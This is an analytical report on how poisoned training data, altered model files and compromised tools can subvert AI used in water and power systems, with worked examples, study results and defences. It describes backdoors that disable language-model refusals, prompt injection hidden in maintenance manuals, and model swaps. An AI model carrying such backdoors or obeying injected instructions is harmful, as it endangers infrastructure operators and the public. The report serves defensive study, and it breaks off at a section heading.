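# How severe data poisoning, model manipulation and tool compromise are for AI in critical infrastructure

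## How critical infrastructure uses AI and where an attacker can alter it

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would endanger a society's safety, economy or health, such as power, water, transport and communications. The companies and public bodies that run them have long used statistical forecasting and automatic control. They are now adding machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. More recently, they have begun to add large language models, the systems behind products like ChatGPT that read and write text.

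An attacker can make such a system misbehave in three ways. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that it learns what the attacker wants. Model manipulation alters or replaces the model's parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) or the file that holds them. Tool compromise takes over or falsifies a tool, connector or data source that the AI system uses while it runs, without changing the parameters.

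In each case the utility's own AI is the target. Attackers also use AI to carry out attacks, which is a separate problem. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a campaign from 2025 and 2026 in which an intruder used commercial language models against several Mexican government bodies, including a water utility in the Monterrey region. According to the security firm Dragos, the intruder looked for a way from compromised office systems into the water controls but failed to reach them.

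### IT, OT and the Purdue model

This report distinguishes throughout between information technology (IT), which handles email, billing, records and planning, and operational technology (OT), which monitors and controls physical equipment such as water valves. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. Its examples include industrial control systems, building automation and transport. A fault in OT can leave a valve open, whereas one in a billing system produces wrong bills.

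Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which divides it into layers from the equipment up to head office. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies used the model to classify how infrastructure operators use AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the closest thing to an official overview of these uses, but it lists "established and potential" uses and does not include figures on how many operators have adopted each.

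Level 0 contains the sensors and actuators, such as tank gauges and pump motors. The guidance lists no AI at this level, but much of the data used to train models at higher levels comes from it. Level 1 contains the local controllers, which are small industrial computers that switch pumps on and off or keep pressure steady. Some newer controllers run a lightweight model, trained in advance, that flags odd readings, balances loads or helps keep the equipment in a known safe state.

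Level 2 supervises a whole process. Its typical software, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from the controllers and displays them on screens from which operators can also send commands. Models at this level monitor for early signs of equipment failure and alert the operator. Level 3 covers a whole site and includes the historian, a database that keeps the readings. Models there predict which machines will need maintenance and recommend actions to the control room. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where language models appear along with AI agents, systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. These systems streamline work between engineering and business departments or search combined IT and OT data for signs of an intrusion, often using data that the operator has exported from the OT network.

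The AI closest to the machinery tends to be small and predictive, with no tools of its own, while the AI that can call tools mostly sits some distance away. An attacker targeting a level 1 model will look first at its training data and model file. An attacker targeting a level 4 agent can also try to alter its tools and documents, but the attack will affect the equipment only if the agent's output reaches it.

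The layers are often less separate in practice than on paper. Equipment vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, and CISA and its partners note that some of these devices need an internet connection to work, which opens a path between a low level and the outside world that the diagram does not show. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that recent attacks hit hundreds of US water systems in at least 12 states. Much of the affected equipment had default passwords or none, was exposed to the open internet and shared a network with non-operational systems. An intruder who finds a pump controller in that condition can command it directly, without first deceiving an AI.

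The agencies advise operators to push data out of the OT network for AI to use, without giving the AI standing access back in, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. An operator who follows this advice denies the AI write access, the permission to change something such as a setpoint (the target value a controller tries to hold) or a work order. However, the US National Security Agency now describes organisations as increasingly integrating AI into OT, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), NIST's plan for a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, includes among its examples autonomous robots and agents that respond to cyber incidents on their own, both of which act as well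 as advise. In the same note, NIST asks industry to send in its current uses of AI, which suggests that NIST does not yet have a full picture either.

### A pump-scheduling model, from sensor to operator

A water utility must decide when to run its pumps. Pumping uses electricity, frequent switching wears out the machines, water that stands too long in a tank loses quality, and an empty tank is an emergency. Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022) turned this decision at one real facility into a machine-learning task in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*. The station has four pumps of different sizes, which run at fixed speed or not at all, and two elevated tanks that together hold 16,000 cubic metres when the water is 10 metres deep. Its human operators fill the tanks before consumption peaks and let the level fall through the day to exchange the water. They keep at least 3 metres in reserve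 for unexpected events, which is roughly 4,800 cubic metres if the tanks have straight sides.

Sensors recorded the facility's operation minute by minute for three years. These records give the model the tank level, the current water consumption, the time of day, the month, its own previous action, how long each pump has run that day, and a marker, used as a proxy for water quality, of whether the level has already dropped below 6 metres. The model can run one of the four pumps or switch them all off.

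An attacker can poison the training data by falsifying readings at the sensor, editing them in the historian or tampering with the copy that goes to the training computer. The simulator that Donâncio and colleagues built can calculate flow and power for any choice of pump, but it cannot generate consumption data, which has to come from the historical record. If an attacker removed the morning peak from that record, a model trained on it could learn to start the morning with too little water in the tanks.

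**Training.** The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. One of the two reward formulas in the paper is

r = e^(−kW/Q) − Bψ + log(1/(P + ω))

Here Q is the flow of water and kW the electrical power, so the first term grows as the pump moves more water per unit of electricity. B, weighted by ψ = 10, is a penalty for a dangerous tank level. It becomes a bonus the first time each day that the level falls to between 3 and 6 metres, because the drop renews the water. P is the time the chosen pump has already run, and ω rises to 30 when the model switches to a pump that has already run that day, so the last term discourages both switching and overusing one pump. These choices are made in the training code, not in the data. An attacker with access to the code could set ψ to zero, and training would no longer penalise low tank levels,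 even though every record the model learned from was genuine.

**The model file and its deployment.** Training produces a file of parameters, which someone copies to the server or controller that will run it. An attacker can manipulate the model during training or anywhere the file is later stored or transferred, including a vendor's download page, an engineer's laptop, the update channel and the server. Many operators will not train the model themselves, so the places where an attacker can alter it begin in the supplier's network.

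Donâncio and colleagues stop at a simulator and a dataset, with no controller in service. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) goes further, using tank levels, electricity tariffs and demand forecasts to recommend pump setpoints to operators. A model like this depends on other software to fetch those inputs every time it runs.

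In newer designs, a language model fetches information by calling tools. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026), which addresses water losses in Jordan, combines a hydraulic simulation fed by live SCADA readings with language models that look up documents and call functions in other programs. *WaterAdmin* (2026) also proposes AI agents to optimise community water distribution. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a language model, a memory that stores knowledge and past actions, and tools, some of which only retrieve information while others change something outside the agent. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to external tools and data.

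Suppose the utility's agent calls the pump model, a weather service and a store of maintenance manuals before it proposes tomorrow's schedule. Tool compromise can occur at any of these connections. An attacker can falsify the forecast, replace the program behind a tool, or hide an instruction in a manual to leave the largest pump off. The last of these is prompt injection, in which a language model reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if its user had given them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that this works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel.

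**The operator.** Finally, the schedule appears on a screen, and an operator accepts, changes or ignores it. In a more automated plant, the schedule goes straight to the controllers. Physical limits can still keep a bad schedule from causing damage, as can the safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system that brings equipment to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. An operator who sees a strange recommendation cannot tell from the screen whether the history, the file or the forecast is at fault.

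### Backdoors and triggers

An altered model may have a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In the first published example of a poisoned backdoor, which Vassilev and colleagues trace to 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the pictures in a training set and changed their labels. The image classifier learned to connect the patch with the false label and then misclassified any picture that carried the patch.

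For the pump model, a trigger might be an unusual combination of month, hour and consumption that makes the model switch off all the pumps. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to include that combination, so the model would probably pass them. Unless the trigger occurs naturally, someone has to produce it in the live readings to activate the backdoor. Both data poisoning and model manipulation can create a backdoor, the first through the training data and the second through direct changes to the model's parameters.

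### Where one route ends and another begins

False sensor readings are the most common source of confusion between the three types of attack. Suppose an attacker makes the tank gauge show 8 metres when the true level is 4. The running pump model gives a wrong answer because its input is wrong, but the model itself is unchanged and behaves correctly again once the readings are correct. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that alter a running model's input as evasion. Under the definitions used here, the gauge is a falsified data source, so the attack counts as tool compromise. It becomes data poisoning only if the utility stores the reading and later trains on it.

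Detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks often retrain on new operating data, because equipment ages and its normal behaviour changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which the attacker exploits this by feeding the detector signals during retraining that imitate the output of corrupted sensors. The detector learns to treat such signals as normal and later misses the real attack.

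Researchers also disagree about how to classify corrupted documents and memories, partly because they call such corruption "poisoning". When an agent reads a false maintenance manual, or a false note in its own memory, its parameters don't change, so the case counts as tool compromise. If the utility later fine-tunes a model on those manuals (continues its training on a smaller, specialised set of examples), the attack is also data poisoning. Kim and colleagues classify attacks differently, by the access an attacker needs. They count tampering with a tool's description among the attacks an outsider can carry out, and group direct manipulation of memory with model poisoning, among the attacks that require a foothold inside the agent. Their scheme helps a defender decide what access to restrict, while sorting by what the attacker changes helps identify what to repair.

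Malicious fine-tuning can be data poisoning or model manipulation, depending on how much of the process the attacker controls. If he can only slip examples into the training set, it is data poisoning, even though the examples change the model's parameters. If he runs the training job, rewrites its code or edits the finished file, it is model manipulation. Vassilev and colleagues count access to a public fine-tuning service as control over the model, so published figures for "model poisoning" may include attacks that this report classes as data poisoning. The distinction matters because an attacker who can only add examples has to work through a training process that someone else designed, and his examples may be filtered out, while one who controls the job or the file can test the altered model and try again until it does what he wants.

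### The questions to put to each route

Severity, the expected harm from a route in a given deployment, depends on the answers to six questions.

- **Access:** Does the attacker need a password to the historian, a place in the vendor's supply chain, or only a document that the agent will read?
- **Reliability:** In what share of attempts does the system do what the attacker intended, a figure that researchers call the attack success rate?
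- **Precision:** Can the attacker choose the pump and the hour, or only make the model worse in general?
- **Dwell time:** How long does the compromise stay hidden before someone discovers it?
- **Reach:** Does the attack affect one pumping station or every customer who installs the same vendor's model?
- **Recovery:** Can the utility restore a clean file or reconnect a genuine data feed, or must it first work out which of three years of readings are false and then train the model again?

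## Poisoning the data a model learns from

Data poisoning works through the operator's own training run, which turns the attacker's false records into wrong parameters. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem with two levels. Let D be the operator's genuine data, P the attacker's records and w the model's parameters. The attacker tries to

choose P to minimise A(w*), where w* is the w that minimises T(D ∪ P, w)

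T is the training loss, the error that the operator's training procedure reduces, and D ∪ P is the two sets of records combined. A is the attacker's loss, which is small when the trained model does what he wants. He can influence w* only through P, so in principle he has to train a model on each candidate set of records to see whether it works. A precise attack therefore needs a copy of the operator's training process, or a good guess at it.

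The kind of poisoning depends on what A measures. In general degradation, A is small when the model does badly across ordinary inputs. In a targeted error, A covers one chosen case, such as a particular false tank reading that a detector ought to catch, and the model's other behaviour changes little. For a backdoor, A combines two requirements, that the model answer correctly on normal inputs and wrongly when the trigger is present. A utility that tests a new model before using it has a fair chance of noticing general degradation, but it will notice a targeted error only if the chosen case is among its tests.

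### How false records get into plant data

The attacker with the least access controls only a sensor. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) assumes that he can replace or reprogram a sensor in the field, or send false values along its cable or radio link, but cannot reach the controller or the control-room network. The false values go to the controller as well as into the training data, so they disturb the process during the attack, and operators may notice.

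An attacker can poison a model by editing archived data, without disturbing the physical process. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual sources of training data: historian exports, old sensor traces, files on engineering workstations, alarm logs and operators' notes. A change to any of these can reach the model. Labelling errors can also poison it. Many attack detectors learn only from "normal" data, so someone has to mark and remove the abnormal periods. If the marked window is an hour off, or two exports are merged carelessly, readings from an attack can enter the training set as normal. Readings from an attack that nobody noticed may also be kept as normal, which would poison the next detector even if the intruder never edited a record.

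Load forecasts use metered consumption to predict how much electricity customers will use. One falsified household meter hardly changes a town's total, so an attacker would target the combined record or the company that makes the forecast. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) cites a 2018 cyberattack on a major US load-forecasting provider as one reason for concern about such data.

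Some grid models learn from calculated examples instead of measurements. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) point out in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* that developers often generate these examples in one program and move them to another for training, so an attacker could alter the file during the transfer.

Periodic retraining gives all these attackers repeated chances, and even if one attempt fails, the next can build on whatever it achieved. Operators can't simply stop retraining. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on a water-treatment testbed in which ordinary drift in the plant's behaviour made a detector trained on old data useless.

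### A worked example: the alarm limit

Suppose an alarm sounds when a reading exceeds the mean plus three standard deviations. The readings have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, so the limit is 106. The system recalculates the limit from each new batch of readings and, as a precaution, leaves out any reading that set off the alarm.

An attacker makes 10% of the readings in the next batch equal 105.9, just inside the limit. The new mean is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 105.9 = 100.59. The new variance is 0.9 × 2² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5.9² = 6.73, so the standard deviation is 2.59. The limit rises to 100.59 + 3 × 2.59, or about 108.4. A reading of 108, which would have triggered the alarm last month, now passes.

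He can repeat this. With 10% of each batch just below the current limit, the limit rises to about 110 at the next retraining and about 112 at the one after. How far it can go depends on the share of readings he controls. If he always places his readings just under the current limit, and that share p is below a tenth, the limit eventually settles at

mean + 3 × (standard deviation) / √(1 − 10p)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the genuine readings. With 1% of the readings he can never push the limit past about 106.3, and with 5% it stops near 108.5. At 10% it never settles, although it climbs more and more slowly, and above 10% it runs away. The one-tenth threshold is specific to the three-standard-deviation rule, but it shows why the share matters for models of this kind: each false reading has to outweigh the genuine ones around it.

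### Attack detectors in water treatment

Kravchik and colleagues tried the same approach on a neural network and, by their account, were the first to poison a continually retrained neural attack detector for industrial control systems. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses the plant's readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs unfamiliar behaviour less accurately than familiar behaviour, so a large enough error triggers an alarm. The data came from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down six-stage plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They included 51 sensor and actuator values, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 staged attacks.

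The researchers chose seven attacks in which a false tank level makes the controller overfill or drain a tank. Their attacker controls one level sensor and knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. The attacker faces two constraints beyond the basic formulation: the poisoned readings must not trigger an alarm, and the retrained detector must not raise false alarms on normal data.

The simpler of the two algorithms takes a normal signal and moves it part of the way towards the signal of the planned attack. If the detector accepts the altered signal, the detector retrains with it included, and the next step starts from there. If the detector raises an alarm, the algorithm takes a smaller step. When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, all seven attacks got past it after 1 to 11 poisoned sequences, each at least one full cycle of the signal long. When it examined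 30 readings at a time, six attacks got past it after 5 to 39 sequences, and the seventh did not succeed within the 300 rounds allowed.

These results somewhat overstate what a real attacker could do. The researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector and used recorded data, modelling only a few sensors at once. In tests on artificial signals, the larger attacks often needed more poisoned data than the whole original training set. Injecting that much data would give operators time to become suspicious, and natural drift in the data may spoil the attack.

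Ozbek and colleagues also used SWaT, but tested eleven detectors against a less sophisticated attacker. They added readings from the staged attacks to the normal training data, without optimising them, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of that data. For most of the detectors, 1% is roughly 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of plant time. They measured the result with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

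| Detector | What it treats as normal | F1 after clean training | Largest F1 loss | Attack readings missed after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | sequences it can reconstruct | 0.881 | 0.442 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | readings in a neighbourhood of usual density | 0.876 | 0.660 | 14% |
| Angle-based detection | readings surrounded by others on all sides | 0.874 | 0.674 | 20% |
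| Feedforward autoencoder | single readings it can reconstruct | 0.867 | 0.302 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | readings close to stored ones | 0.848 | 0.648 | 23% |
| One-class support vector machine | readings inside a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 | 29% |
| Principal component analysis | readings that follow the main joint patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 | 31% |
| Histogram score | common values of each variable | 0.771 | 0.007 | 34% |
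| Cluster-based outlier factor | readings near a large cluster | 0.754 | 0.182 | 39% |
| Isolation forest | readings that are hard to separate from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 42% |
| Minimum covariance determinant | readings near a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 | 32% |

Four of the five best detectors performed far worse when attack readings made up 1% of the training data, the smallest share tested. The LSTM autoencoder's score fell from 0.881 to 0.440 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.848 to 0.335. The nearest-neighbour detector flags a reading when it lies far from the fifth-closest reading in its training data, so a handful of attack readings in that data is enough to make a similar attack look normal. Principal component analysis is less affected because it summarises how all the variables move together, and 1% of the data barely changes that summary.

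A utility that picks its detector by clean test scores would therefore tend to choose one that is vulnerable to poisoning. The more resistant detectors also have drawbacks. The isolation forest performed no worse under poisoning, but it misses 42% of attack readings even without it.

The size of the collapse depends partly on how Ozbek and colleagues split their data. For most of the detectors, they divided the readings at random, so a planted reading may come from the same staged attack as a test reading, only a second apart. This resembles an intruder who can write a rehearsal of his planned attack into the archive more than it resembles an old, unrelated incident that entered the training data by accident. They also kept the data for setting the alarm thresholds clean, which favors the defender, since someone who has reached the archive might corrupt that data too.

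Ozbek and colleagues also added small random noise to as much as 10% of the normal records, with almost no effect. Random errors tend to cancel out. The researchers warn that they did not test biased or coordinated changes, which a deliberate attacker would choose.

### Load forecasts and grid models

*A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* describes a simple attack on load forecasting, in which the attacker raises a random k% of the historical load values by p%. The model is a standard multiple linear regression, which fits the average load for given conditions, so raising 20% of the values by 30% raises the forecasts by an estimated 6%. The utility then buys or generates power it doesn't need. An attacker who wants to cause blackouts lowers the values instead, so that the utility has too little generation ready.

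Agah and colleagues poisoned models that calculate how much each power station should produce. Grid operators solve this problem, called optimal power flow, about every 15 minutes to find the cheapest output that meets demand without overloading a line. Conventional solvers are slow, and neural networks trained on their answers are much faster. The attacker knows the data and roughly how the network is built, and can change the demand values in the training set by up to 75% in whichever direction increases the error. The researchers trained the networks on 200 examples from a simulated grid with 200 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

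They compared three designs. The first penalises the network during training when it breaks a physical limit. Its average cost error rose from 11% to 220%, and its average distance from a workable solution rose from 0.06 to about 30. The second, DC3, corrects the network's answer step by step. It did no better, and its cost error rose from under 2% to 277%. The third, LOOP-LC, uses a final mathematical step to map every answer into the range the grid can physically carry. Its answers stayed workable throughout, but its cost error rose from 4% to 11%.

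A 75% shift in demand hardly seems subtle. Agah and colleagues argue that operators would notice values that had doubled or dropped to zero but would miss smaller changes because most of the numbers in the dataset are very small. A utility that compared the file with its own metered demand would probably catch the change. The comparison between the designs is more useful, because LOOP-LC's final step holds regardless of what the training data contained.

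The newest work plants backdoors in forecasting models. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents GridTroj, a method based on the observation that the cost of a forecasting error depends on its timing as well as its size. A large error at three in the morning may cost nothing, while a smaller one at the evening peak forces the operator to buy power at the worst moment. GridTroj first finds the part of the forecast that most affects operating cost. It then searches past records for real patterns that would be costly there, adjusts them within physical limits, and trains the forecaster to produce such a pattern whenever the trigger appears in the recent readings. The paper reports more disruption than earlier backdoors caused, across three grid-operation tasks. It also criticises an earlier poisoning method that altered half of the training samples, a share that would be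 hard to hide.

The attacker can't see the forecasting model's design, but can either supply poisoned data or train the poisoned model and hand it over, which is model manipulation.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) backdoored a model that detects voltage faults on a simulated 123-bus distribution grid, so that it would classify a fault as normal operation when the data contained a trigger. They poisoned between 10% and 40% of the training data and report that the attack worked at 10% and became stronger as the share grew. Accuracy on clean data fell from 0.87 to 0.84. An operator who had a clean model for comparison might investigate that drop, but one who had seen only the poisoned model would take 0.84 for its normal performance. The attack in this study requires a lot of access, because the attacker must receive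 error signals during training and later control a device on the grid that adds the trigger to live data.

The longer the period a model's training data covers, the more false readings an attacker needs to make up the same share of it. A tenth of three years of pump records is more than three and a half months of readings. For a detector that retrains each week on only the past week's data, a tenth is about 17 hours.

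### Language models: a count instead of a share

Until recently, researchers also measured the poisoning of language models as a share of the training data. Large models train on so much text that an attacker would have to forge an enormous amount to reach even 0.1% of it, which suggested that bigger models were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

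The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

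Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. A perplexity increase of 50 is enough to indicate visibly damaged text.

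The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. At all sizes, the backdoor appeared after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had trained on in between.

Souly and colleagues checked the result on another behaviour by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

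The contrast with the alarm limit may arise because the limit is an average, which genuine readings pull back. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in clean text, so billions of clean documents contain nothing that contradicts the poisoned ones. If this explanation is right, backdoors in plant models might also depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share. Jean and Kuniyilh's results can't show whether they do, because the number and the share rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

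The study doesn't settle how much this should worry a utility. Anthropic describes the behaviours studied as simple and low-stakes, and notes that earlier work found it harder to plant more complex ones, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. In a water company, an assistant with this backdoor would produce gibberish when it opened a manual that contained the trigger. That might take the assistant out of service, but it wouldn't make it operate equipment. Souly and colleagues leave backdoors that make agents carry out harmful actions in specific circumstances to later work, and 250 documents may not be enough for those. It is also unclear whether the number of documents needed stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

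The backdoor must also survive the rest of training. When the researchers continued training the Pythia models on clean text, the language switch gradually became less reliable. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures, too few for them to draw a general rule. Developers also post-train models to be helpful assistants that refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. One earlier team found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but had inserted them at a later stage of training.

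Anthropic raises a further objection to its own headline figure of 250 documents, which is that writing them is easy but getting them into a particular developer's training set is hard. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. However, Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would have been about 0.27% of one widely used training set and far more than 250 documents. Poisoning training data looks feasible for an attacker who doesn't mind which model is affected, but it is much harder to reach the one model that a particular utility will buy in two years' time.

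### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is a more likely route into a specific utility, because the utility or its contractor assembles the data. A company that adapts a language model to its own work orders and fault reports might use a few thousand examples, many of them written by outside maintenance firms. Souly and colleagues mention such contractors as a possible way in, and say that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the public web.

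They ran the fine-tuning version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service. The training data trained the model to refuse harmful requests, except when a trigger followed the request. The absolute number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked. For Llama, this held as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and ignored phrases that only resembled it. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

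This experiment comes closer to real harm than the gibberish one, because the planted behaviour switches off a safety rule. Adding many good examples to dilute a few bad ones, a defence a utility might try, had very little effect over the range that Souly and colleagues tested. They also cite an older result in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a smaller model treat chosen words as negative.

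Poisoned data can also come from inside a company. If the company trains a model on reports that its own AI agents wrote, an error planted in one agent can pass into the new model.

### How well the defences work

The most basic precaution is a provenance record, which shows where each piece of training data came from, who changed it and when. If the historian computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's readings as they arrive, a mismatch would expose later changes to the archive or to the file on its way to the training computer. It would not detect the attack Kravchik and colleagues describe, in which the readings were false before the historian received them. A utility that buys a language model usually has no such record for its training data and depends on the developer's.

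Filtering removes suspicious records before training, but choosing what to compare them with is difficult. In the alarm example, the system discarded every reading above the current alarm limit, but the attack still worked because the attacker was raising that limit. Keeping the filter fixed at the original limit of 106 works better, because an attacker who controls a tenth of the readings can then raise the alarm limit to 108.4 but no further, however many times the system retrains. However, a fixed filter also rejects readings that reflect genuine changes in the plant, so someone has to review it from time to time.

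Text filters would easily catch documents full of random tokens, but they may miss subtler poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who taught a model a response to a particular prompt without including either in the training text.

Robust training limits the influence of bad records. For the alarm, the utility could replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a suitably scaled median distance from that median. The same 10% of poisoned readings would then move the limit to about 107.1, however high the attacker set them, because a median depends on how many values lie above it, not how far above it they are. The load-forecasting work applies a related idea, a regression that gives less weight to outliers.

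A method described as "robust" can still be vulnerable to poisoning. The minimum covariance determinant method is designed to ignore the most extreme data, but its F1 score still fell by 0.126 in Ozbek and colleagues' tests, more than that of ordinary principal component analysis.

Kravchik and colleagues tried three changes to the detector. Lowering the alarm threshold made many attacks fail, and on SWaT they could set it well below their default without causing false alarms. Examining longer sequences of readings also helped, but lowered the detection score by 2% to 4%. They also ran two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long, so that the same poisoned data had to work against both. On artificial signals, the attacker then needed 62 poisoned sequences, compared with 8 against one detector alone and 5 against the other. Their attacker controlled only one sensor,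 and they left attacks using several sensors for later work.

A utility can also hold new data for a period, such as three months, before adding it to the training set. An intrusion found within that time then does no lasting damage to the model. A longer wait leaves the model more out of date, which is the problem retraining is meant to solve. To avoid this delay, the utility can instead retrain on schedule but compare the new model with the old one before switching over. For an attack detector, it can replay recordings of known attacks to both. If the new detector misses an attack that the old one caught, the utility should find out why. This check would have exposed most of the damage that Ozbek and colleagues measured, but it will miss a backdoor and any targeted error for which the utility has no recording.

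Physical plausibility checks test whether readings agree with each other. If the tank gauge at Donâncio and colleagues' pumping station shows the level rising by a metre but the flow meters record no matching surplus of water, one of them is wrong. An attacker who falsifies only the gauge will fail this check. Kravchik and colleagues caution that related sensors often share a location, a supplier and the same protection, so an attacker who can reach one may reach them all. GridTroj is harder to catch with these checks because its false forecasts start from patterns that really occurred.

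The same idea works when applied to a model's outputs. LOOP-LC kept poisoned models within the grid's physical limits but let costs rise, so checks of this kind are better at protecting equipment than at controlling costs.

For plant models, the defences complement each other reasonably well, because fingerprints check the archive, plausibility checks test the sensor readings and replayed attacks test the finished detector. A patient attacker who controls several related sensors could still evade them, and so could a backdoor. Buyers of language models can carry out few of these checks.

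### Recovery when the bad records are unknown

If the utility knows which records are false, it can delete them and retrain the model. For a small plant model, this may take an afternoon. Recovery is harder in the more likely case, where the utility learns that someone had access to the historian, perhaps for months, but can't tell what they changed.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on data from before the intrusion. This requires an estimate of when the intrusion began, a dated copy of the training data stored where the intruder couldn't reach it, and preferably the old model as well. The retrained model will be somewhat out of date, and the amount of data lost depends on the dwell time. After a two-week intrusion the loss is trivial, but after a two-year intrusion, the pumping station with three years of records would be left with only one year of data, covering each season once.

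Without a trustworthy date, the utility has to test the records themselves. It can compare tank levels with the pumps' electricity use, or metered demand with bills, as long as the intruder didn't control those sources too. It can also retrain the model with one month left out at a time and see whether the bad behaviour disappears. Three years of data would take 36 training runs, which is practical for a small model. This works only if the utility knows the bad behaviour and what triggers it, and if most of the poison is in one month. If the attacker spread it evenly, all 36 models would still be slightly wrong. As a last resort, the utility can collect new data from inspected sensors and run the pumps by the old rules in the meantime, possibly for a year.

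A utility can't retrain a general language model from scratch. If it fine-tuned one on suspect data, it can return to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning with records checked by hand, which is feasible for a few thousand examples. If the poison is in the developer's training text, the utility can wait for a corrected version or switch to another model. Further training on clean data may weaken the backdoor, as it did in the Pythia experiments, but the utility doesn't know the trigger, so it couldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone.

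## Altering the model itself

An attacker who can write to the model no longer depends on the operator's training run. He chooses the parameters w himself, and his problem becomes

choose w to minimise A(w) + λR(w)

A is again the attacker's loss. R measures how much the altered model's answers differ from the genuine model's on ordinary inputs, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed. He has both models, so he can calculate both terms. If the trigger works only half the time, or ordinary accuracy drops by a percentage point, he can adjust the model and test it again without anyone else seeing the failed versions.

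The access needed to alter a model is usually harder to get than the access needed to poison its training data, because the attacker must get into the vendor's build system, the store that holds finished models, or the computer that runs them.

### Replacing the file

Companies often keep finished models in a registry, from which servers fetch the current version. An attacker who can write to the registry or to a vendor's update channel can replace the genuine model with one he has prepared elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this a model swap in *AI Integrity*, a report mainly about AI in the US government. A model swap is the only direct alteration of a model that they say concerns them.

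They consider cruder changes easy to spot. Setting many parameters to zero leaves visible zeros in the file. Adding random noise makes the model's error jump, which stands out because developers save copies of a model throughout training and record the error of each. A utility that receives only the finished file has no such record, although it would probably notice if its forecasts became much worse.

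A server that doesn't check its files will run any file with the expected name, so an attack success rate for the swap itself means little. The uncertain parts are whether the attacker can get write access and how well the replacement imitates the original. Checking the file's fingerprint before loading it stops the swap, unless the attacker can also change the fingerprint on record.

### Fine-tuning in a backdoor

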